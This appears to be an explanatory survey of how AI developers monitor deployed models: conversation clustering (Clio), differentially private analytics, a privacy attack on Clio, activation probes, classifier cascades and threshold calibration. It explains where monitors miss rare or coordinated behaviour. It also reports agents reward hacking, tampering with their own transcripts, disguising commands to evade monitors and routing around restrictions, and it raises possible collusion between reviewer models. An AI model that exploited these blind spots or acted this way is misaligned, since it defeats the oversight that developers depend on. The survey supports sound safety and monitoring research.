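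The clearest successes involved many accounts doing the same thing. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the system, dates the discovery to late September 2024. Another cluster exposed automated accounts that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play, and a third case led to people reselling access to Claude.

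Several of these operations varied their wording enough to escape simple text matching, but Clio still grouped them because their summaries had similar meanings.

Analysts can also filter the traffic before clustering it. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations related to American politics or voting, and Clio then clustered only those. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed as a result was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. The company ran a similar search in October 2024, after it released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer.

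Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the company's existing safety classifiers. They had Claude give each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were informative.

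Where the classifiers flagged much more than the concern scores suggested, the flags were often false positives. They flagged job seekers' résumés, probably because of the personal details in them, as well as programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Where the concern scores were higher, the classifiers flagged too little. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

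This comparison uses Claude's concern score as the ground truth. In a check on 200 conversations, half of which the safety systems had already flagged, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human judgements, which is good enough for finding clusters worth investigating. But if the model and the classifiers both miss some kind of harm, their scores will agree, so nobody will investigate it.

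### Where a rare conversation disappears

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio does not help to find behaviour that is rare but could have serious consequences, for example when one person misuses the model in an extreme way.

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations in a day and gives someone a working synthesis route for a nerve agent in one of them. A random sample of a million will almost certainly miss that conversation. If the sample includes it, the small model has to summarise it in two sentences. In a manual check of 100 random conversations, 93 had accurate summaries. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which would help in this case.

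Clustering is a bigger obstacle. K-means puts every summary in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. If there are 10,000 clusters with an average of 100 members, the summary about the nerve agent will probably join 99 summaries of ordinary chemistry questions. The larger model reads 50 of the 100, so it has an even chance of missing the dangerous one. Even if it reads that summary, its instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries and not just one or two. An analyst would then see a cluster with a name like "Explain organic chemistry reactions".

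A very unusual request might get a cluster of its own, but an ordinary run would delete that cluster for falling below the aggregation threshold. A safety run keeps small clusters, so an analyst could in principle find the request there, provided that it was sampled, its summary mentioned what made it unusual, and the analyst noticed the cluster's name among thousands of others.

Anthropic does not disclose its thresholds, but suppose a cluster needs at least 50 conversations. In a sample of one in a thousand, a behaviour must then occur in about 50,000 of the day's billion conversations before it is likely to appear. Clio is in effect a heavy-hitter method that uses topics as keys. It handles paraphrase far better than a sketch does, but like a sketch it misses behaviours that are too rare. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters secret because somebody who knew it could work out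 how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Filtering all the traffic first would lower this limit. At 2024 prices, it would cost roughly $300,000 to have the small model read a billion short conversations and answer one yes-or-no question about each. Clio could then cluster everything that passed the filter, rather than a sample. It would find the nerve agent only if the filter recognised it.

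More simply, an operator could use the small model to monitor individual conversations by sending every conversation with a concern score of 5 directly to a reviewer. Cluster averages can't be used this way, because one conversation with a score of 5 among 99 with a score of 1 raises the average only to 1.04.

### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic developed another method to monitor agents that operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe it as early research in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries to give an overview of a larger body of activity.

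Summarising many sessions together helps when one session isn't enough to tell whether an action is harmful. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or taking part in click fraud, which means generating false clicks to cheat advertisers. A summary of 10,000 sessions in which the same customer had Claude click on advertisements and do nothing else is much stronger evidence of fraud than any one of those sessions.

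A rare action can still get lost as summaries are themselves summarised. If each of three levels has a 90% chance of keeping a dangerous detail, the detail reaches the top 73% of the time. Whether a model keeps the detail depends heavily on its instructions. A model told to describe typical behaviour will drop a single odd session, as Clio does, while one told to pass on the most worrying behaviour may keep it. The second instruction produces more false alarms, since almost any large set of sessions contains something that looks worrying out of context.

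### Using people's reactions

OpenAI has tried using users' reactions to find failures in ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which language models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then judge whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and the system groups the problems they find by theme. The conversations come from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

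Some users complained openly. One asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but worded the request ambiguously. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. Without that complaint, the code might have looked like a reasonable answer. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

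Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This signal is useful but weak. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, selecting those with a worsening mood raises the share only to about two in 1,000, so recognising violations still depends almost entirely on the judges. More capable judges did this better. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 outperformed the earlier models o3 and o1 at detecting problems and estimating their severity.

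Sheahan also checked the method against known differences between models. The judges found from the conversations alone that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This suggests that the method can detect a broad change in behaviour after a new release, including one that no single conversation would reveal.

Relying on users' reactions works much less well for misuse, because a person who wants a dangerous answer is pleased to get it. Sheahan describes one possible romance scam that the judges found, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card. They found it only because the message described the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. There is also no user reaction when an agent misbehaves while nobody is watching.

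### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a similar system at Google that satisfies differential privacy. It starts with summaries and embeddings, as Clio does, and then adds noise at several points:

1. A private version of k-means publishes noisy cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
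2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations.

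The last step can't leak anything new, because it uses only data that are already private. But the description can't mention anything outside the keyword list. If people begin to misuse a model in a way that no keyword describes, the system may put their conversations in a cluster and describe that cluster in terms that conceal what they are doing.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million conversations and measured how many of the topics in a non-private system's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The table shows the sum of the privacy parameters for all the stages, including the choice of keywords. A smaller sum means stronger privacy.

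| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the second row to 300 in the last. Going from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the summaries but more than a third of the topic coverage, so the lost clusters may have been the ones that covered unusual subjects. Liu and colleagues suspect this but could not tell which topics were affected.

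Differential privacy does not inherently require losses this large. An alarm for one known danger could respond to about three records at an ε of 5, by the previous section's calculation. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to their clustering algorithm, which places many centres where there are no conversations when privacy is strong. Better algorithms may recover some of the loss, though finding unknown groups is harder than answering a fixed question.

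Language models that compared the two systems' summaries rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases. But both systems scored poorly when a model rated each summary separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Urania protects single conversations, but not everything a user has written. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) extends the protection to all of a user's records together. The operator of its system, DP-SPIN, fixes a list of concepts before looking at the data. DP-SPIN gives each record a total weight of at most one, divided among a few matching concepts. It adds up each user's weights, scales them down if they exceed a limit B, and adds noise to the totals across all users. A language model then writes a report from the noisy totals, and a program checks that every number, comparison and ranking in the report matches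 them.

Fixing the concepts in advance makes it possible to compare one month with the next. Clio's clusters are poorly suited to this. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a change in a cluster's size may be caused by the method rather than by a change in the conversations. A fixed list of concepts could show that complaints about an agent acting without permission had doubled since the spring, but it would miss any kind of complaint not on the list.

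The limit on each user also hides a prolific offender. Suppose the system uses Laplace noise, a standard choice, with B = 5 and ε = 1. A person who has 500 conversations about one fraud adds at most 5 to that fraud's total, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where no one was trying to avoid detection.

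Both systems are designed for an operator that already holds the text. Google has built another for data that start on people's phones, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). It uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the server's owner cannot look into. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, each phone encrypts the data selected for sending and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. Only software on that list can decrypt the data. A language model inside the sealed area interprets the text, and only totals with a user-level privacy guarantee come out.

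Google uses the system for Recorder, its app for recording and transcribing speech, and has published the code so that outsiders can check it. The system adds noise to the total instead of on each phone, so it avoids the huge errors of local privacy. It suits questions such as how often a feature fails. According to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, companies also need to know whether a model is drifting, as when a translation model struggles with new slang. But if something in the totals looks dangerous, nobody can open the conversations behind them.

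### Testing the informal protections

Most deployed systems rely on thresholds and instructions to protect privacy, and researchers have tried to measure how well these work. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered and summarised the conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. After Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like an identifier, none leaked.

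The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta also didn't test the two defences separately, so it's unclear how much the threshold contributed. The threshold removed little of the data, but it reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They studied an attacker who adds conversations to the data that a system like Clio analyses, then reads the published descriptions to learn about one particular user. They used a local copy of Clio built from the published prompts, not Anthropic's own system. They mixed 100 synthetic medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one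 symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

The attacker could extract the disease with almost complete certainty in up to 65% of cases when a copy of Clio ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the figure was 17%. The attack also worked less often in larger data sets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the rate was 26% among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's published analyses have used hundreds of thousands or millions of chats.

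Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, because a privacy system has to protect every user, not only the average one. Their results for the automated privacy audit are harder to discount. Across all four model families, 163 cluster descriptions revealed the disease, and the audit rejected none of them and gave more than half the best possible grade. A stronger model did no better as the auditor. Its reasoning was that age and gender were common information and that the descriptions contained no names, but this did not account for the combination, which could point to one person. Anthropic measured 98% accuracy in its own test, but on examples with deliberately inserted private details, which may have been easier to recognise.

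Urania resisted the attack better than Clio. With an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker claimed to have extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Both values of ε are far too large to offer much formal protection, so the result suggests that even weak noise makes an attacker less certain. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack.

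Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company acknowledged that this kind of attack posed a risk but questioned how feasible it was in practice. It said it was exploring defences, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

### Opening the system to outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which outside researchers used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received cluster descriptions and totals but never saw a conversation. Anthropic then published the results it had shared with them.

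Before publication, the company gave the clusters to a privacy team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The team identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's software.

In its account of the risks, Anthropic judges that planting conversations would be far more difficult for an attacker than the reward justifies. The attacker would not know which question the researchers were asking, or when to act, since Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and then pass both automated and human review. Sampling also protects the target, because a study that takes one conversation in 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including the one the attacker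 wants.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit tested the wrong attacker. An outside researcher, or somebody who knows one, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic considered malicious researchers and planted conversations separately, but not together. Its protection therefore depends on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions, and Annamalai and colleagues note that malicious actors reportedly already send traffic on that scale. The audit could not settle whether such an attack would work, because the Imperial team started from finished results and could not add anything to the data.

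The pilot also showed that cluster descriptions need care when used as evidence of danger. Anthropic wrote its prompts to favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to report a problem whenever it is asked for one, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to give every question a "nothing notable" option and not to estimate how common a harm is from cluster size. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to descriptions of a conversation's topic, and Anthropic has not validated them for judgements about how the model behaved.

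Some clusters revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. The company passed these to its safety staff and shared most of them with the researchers, but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Outsiders can therefore learn much about what people try to misuse Claude for, but little about the methods that work. Across the three studies, Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed.

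After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. It has not published the numbers, but if the minimum were 50 users, a behaviour would have to involve at least 0.02% of a sample of 250,000 conversations to appear as its own cluster. With a minimum of 500, that rises to 0.2%. Anthropic merges some of the clusters that fall short with others instead of removing them, so a small group of people doing something dangerous may appear in the results under a name that mostly describes what other people were doing.

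## Scoring every interaction with probes and model reviewers

A system that describes groups of conversations can miss a single dangerous one at any step from sampling to labelling. The alternative is to score each interaction separately and raise an alarm when a score is high enough, which can catch a behaviour the first time it occurs.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second model of similar ability check every interaction could double the cost of running the first. Developers now avoid most of this expense by using probes, which need hardly any extra computation. The probes pass a small share of the traffic to model reviewers, language models that read and judge each interaction they receive.

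### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its layers. A linear probe takes the list x from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of danger:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples of dangerous and harmless text through the model and save the activations. They then adjust the weights w and the constant b, without changing the language model, until p is close to 1 for the dangerous examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones.

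The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the computation needed for a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The ratio is higher if the probe reads only one layer or the alternative is a larger model, so published figures range from ten thousand to a million.

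Only the operator that runs the model can save this way, because a business that buys access to someone else's model receives text and no activations. Even the operator has to run stored conversations through the model again to score them with a new probe.

### Tests on high-stakes conversations

The million-fold figure comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes were trained to detect interactions in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

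OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, and a probe might have learned to detect those words instead of high stakes. So McKenzie and colleagues had it invent situations first, then write requests for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and any that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested the probes on six other collections of text, including medical notes, tool calls and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

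An interaction has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules and chose an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It ranked high-stakes cases above the others about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are too inaccurate to justify acting on users directly but could serve as a first filter.

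They also found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe will be used improved it significantly. An operator that discovers a new kind of misuse may therefore be able to update its probe within a day, without waiting to collect thousands of cases.

These results come from test sets in which half the cases were high-stakes. GPT-4o labelled the cases, though manual checks largely agreed with its labels. The high-stakes category is also much broader than dangerous behaviour. It includes a patient's question about a drug dose, for example, and nearly all such questions in a real deployment are innocent.

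### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to recognise because they resemble legitimate security work. The main technical problem was that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, such as requests accompanied by several software projects, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

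Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens dilutes a short dangerous passage, because fifty tokens make up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest token score solves this but gives a harmless prompt 900,000 chances to produce a high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and using the highest average.

| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
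|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Probe using single highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

The window probe performs nearly as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade combines the two by using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sending the remaining cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the cascade sent 8% of cases to the language model, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that all their methods are still far from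 solving the problem.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer of the model and scores the answer as the model writes it. Training the probe is difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the opening has little effect on training. It also averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

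When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Both scores are log-odds, and a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. For example, a probe score of 4 (a 98% probability of harm) and a classifier score of −2 (12%) combine to 1.3 (79%).

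Anthropic ran this cascade on a month of real traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first version of the system. At those rates, the classifier would check 55 million of every billion exchanges, and the cascade would refuse 500,000. Some refusals would be right, but most would probably be false alarms because dangerous requests are so rare. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation Anthropic needed to check every exchange with a classifier.

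The company also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers had found five weaknesses in an earlier cascade without probes, in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.7. The result therefore shows that the new system, which is cheaper to run, is roughly as strong as the old one, but is weak evidence that the new system is stronger.

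### A probe for cheating

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* observes that the systems at Google and Anthropic look for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for one kind of model misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by finding the answer key or manipulating the grader.

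Goodfire, which sells software for examining the insides of models, built a probe for cheating from simple synthetic coding examples. The probe measured activations along a direction, which the researchers calculated as the difference between the average activations in examples with and without cheating. To check what this direction represented, they searched for internet texts that activated it strongly, and found passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and about a program that had cheated by hiding information it would need later.

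The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common tests for agents. Their probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Reviewers can't always rely on the written record. According to Goodfire, agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

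These rates make reward hacking much easier to study than sabotage, the behaviour operators fear most. A probe's false alarms hardly matter when at least half of all runs involve cheating, but they would far outnumber correct alarms if only one run in a million involved sabotage. A probe for sabotage would also be harder to train, because researchers have few real examples and would depend on staged ones.

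### The arithmetic of a cascade

Each stage of a cascade reduces the number of false alarms but can also discard a dangerous interaction. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95%, and a model reviewer and an investigating agent have 90% each. If their errors are independent, together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77%.

Suppose again that a day's traffic contains a billion interactions, of which 100 are dangerous. The probe forwards 5% of harmless interactions, and the reviewer and the agent each forward 1% of the harmless ones they receive. If the reviewer uses 1 unit of compute to read an interaction, the probe uses 1/20,000 of a unit to score one, and the agent uses 100 units to investigate one.

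| Stage | Interactions examined | Dangerous ones passed on | Harmless ones passed on | Units of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1 billion | 95 | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Model reviewer | 50 million | 86 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Investigating agent | 500,000 | 77 | 5,000 | 50 million |

People then receive about 5,077 cases, of which 1.5% are real. Reviewing them at a minute each takes 85 hours a day, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for the single monitor in the first section. Sending everything to the reviewer would take a billion units, ten times as much as the whole cascade, and sending everything to the agent would take 100 billion.

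Later stages can't recover what the probe discards, so operators set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. Raising the probe's sensitivity to 99% would increase overall sensitivity only to 80%, because the other two stages together still miss 19% of the dangerous interactions that reach them. To get above 90% overall, all three stages need a sensitivity of about 97%.

The stages' errors are rarely independent. With the same three sensitivities, the cascade could catch anywhere from 75% of dangerous interactions, if each stage misses different ones, to 90%, if the stages tend to miss the same ones. Correlated errors affect false alarms much more. If the probe wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the reviewer may wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the reviewer and the agent each pass on 10% of the harmless cases they receive instead of 1%, people get 500,000 false alarms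 a day instead of 5,000, and precision falls to 0.015%. An operator should therefore measure a reviewer's false positive rate on the cases that the probe escalates, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic may be far too low.

Combining different kinds of monitor helps. On attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers, and used less compute.

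### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI applied model review to the coding agents its staff used before it built a full cascade. In March 2026 the company said GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was checking nearly all of this traffic. The model received everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

The reviewer found agents disguising commands to evade monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. One agent had received hundreds of identical questions about the time, apparently from an automated script. It began to answer with instructions to delete the user's login keys, which OpenAI attributed to extreme confusion. Nobody would likely have written a rule for that behaviour in advance, so a reviewer with a general instruction to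 look for misconduct has a clear advantage over a list of known signatures.

OpenAI said it had found no sabotage, scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals) or deliberate underperformance. It also said the reviewer had flagged everything employees reported independently, and more. That is a fairly weak test, since employees mainly notice behaviour that disrupts their work.

By October, OpenAI was running probes before the model reviewer. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to whatever remains after these layers.

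The random share does little to catch a single event. If the probes catch 95% of dangerous actions, the random share raises the chance that any given one reaches the reviewer from 95% to 95.25%. It helps far more with behaviour that recurs. If the probes miss a new kind of misconduct every time and it happens 100 times, the reviewer has a 99.4% chance of receiving at least one instance. The operator can then train the probes to recognise it, and can use the random share to estimate how much else they miss. But in the cascade above, the random share would nearly double the reviewer's workload, from 50 million interactions to 97.5 million.

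Half an hour is quick for a human review, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in that time. The March system could therefore discover misconduct and limit its consequences, but it could not reliably stop a first harmful action.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Every stage needs a threshold, and long sessions make it harder to choose one. Suppose a monitor checks each step of an agent's work with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a harmless session of 200 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% if the errors are independent.

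Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, control the false alarm rate for the whole session. Their monitor gives each step a safety score and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. The operator collects n sessions that people have confirmed to be safe and chooses the highest λ that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R is the share of these sessions that would have raised an alarm and ε is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 safe sessions and an ε of 1%, at most nine may raise an alarm. The operator therefore finds the lowest score in each session and sets λ so that only nine sessions ever fall below it.

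This rule guarantees a false alarm rate of at most ε on average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can still give a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds ε. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen fraction δ of possible sets, but its more cautious threshold misses more of the dangerous behaviour.

Detecting rare behaviour requires a very low false alarm rate, and the extra term 1/(n + 1) means the operator needs many safe sessions to guarantee one. For a rate of one in a million, the operator needs at least 999,999 safe sessions, none of which may raise an alarm. The stricter guarantee, with 95% confidence, takes about three million. In the billion-interaction example, half the alarms are real when the false alarm rate is 9 in 100 million. Reaching that rate would take 11 million safe sessions, even for the guarantee that holds only on average. Schirmer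 and colleagues tested the method at false alarm rates from 5% to 50%, where a few hundred sessions are enough.

The guarantee depends on the calibration sessions coming from the same distribution as the live traffic. A new product, a new group of users, an update to the model or an attacker who adapts to the monitor can break this assumption. The operator also has to know that the calibration sessions were safe, so wrong labels break the guarantee too. The operator can recalibrate after each change, but the guarantee doesn't hold in the meantime, and the operator may not notice the change.

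A low false alarm rate also doesn't show that a monitor catches dangerous behaviour, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for missed detections, but it requires labelled examples of dangerous sessions that resemble future ones. Detection also depends on the quality of the scores, because a threshold can't add information that they lack. In their main experiments, the monitor caught nearly all harmful answers when its scores came from a classifier trained on similar data. With a general-purpose safety classifier on conversations from people trying to provoke harmful answers, it caught fewer than 80%.

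### Alarms at the wrong moment

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measures both whether and when a monitor flags a harmful session. Most tests measure only whether it does. The benchmark contains about 6,200 records of agents at work and covers two threats. In one, a user divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The other is prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains malicious instructions.

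Each harmful record has a marked window that runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and forwards the stolen passwords at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that was still innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the damage.

The table shows results for four of the 17 monitors, all using Google's Gemma 4 model, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless records.

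| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks: flagged | Divided tasks: flagged in the window | Injections: flagged | Injections: flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that a model extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

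The monitor that judged the whole conversation detected prompt injection barely better than chance, because harmful text in an email looks the same whether the agent obeys it or ignores it. Asking the same model to judge the agent's actions fixed this and barely reduced its performance on divided tasks. Most of the badly timed alarms on those tasks came too early, often at preparatory steps. Early alarms are a problem for a monitor that blocks actions, but they may help a reviewer working afterwards.

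Pramod and colleagues also created records in which the model refuses the harmful request. When the model refused at the point where the agent would first have committed to harm, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these records on most models. The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. In a deployment where the model usually refuses dangerous requests, they could make up a large share of the reviewers' work. But an operator looking for dangerous people might want some of these alarms, since someone who is refused may try again. It would make sense to record refused requests under the account and reserve urgent alerts for answers and actions that went ahead.

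The benchmark has two limitations for large deployments. A false positive rate of 10% would mean 100 million alarms in a billion interactions, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform at a usable threshold. A single Gemma model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and real agents may misbehave in less recognisable ways.

### Models that review their own kind

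When a company uses its own model to review agents built on the same or a similar model, the reviewer may share the agents' faults. Training that led an agent to treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around may also lead the reviewer to excuse that behaviour. In the worst case, a model working against its developers might fail to report another copy of itself.

A shared fault does more damage than you would expect from the cascade's error rates. If a cascade catches 77% of dangerous actions and its misses are random, an agent that repeats an action 20 times is almost certain to be caught at least once. But if the reviewer consistently classifies that action as acceptable, it will pass all 20. Sending the reviewer a larger random sample doesn't help, because it would make the same mistake on the additional actions.

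A member of OpenAI's monitoring team has acknowledged that collusion between models is a concern and that the company needs to measure it. He argued that using the strongest models as reviewers still makes sense, because the main fault OpenAI sees in its agents is that they try too hard to complete the task. This argument is reasonable for the misconduct found so far, but much of the evidence for it comes from the same reviewers. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, check each session. The older models add some independence, but less if they learned from similar data.

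Probes offer a different kind of evidence because they measure activations instead of relying on a model's output. But they learn from labelled data, so they can repeat the labeller's mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they used labels from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe read. Tests in which people decide the right answers are better at catching shared mistakes. OpenAI lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its internal traffic among its methods for evaluating the system.

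Reviewers may also have less written reasoning to check in future. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training increase their control over what they write. OpenAI expects its models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. Its system card for the Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour in large public deployments and says there is "no substitute" for it. The company sees monitoring mainly as a way to learn about misbehaviour. This answers the objection candidly, but it also means that the company does not expect its reviewers to make an untrustworthy model safe.

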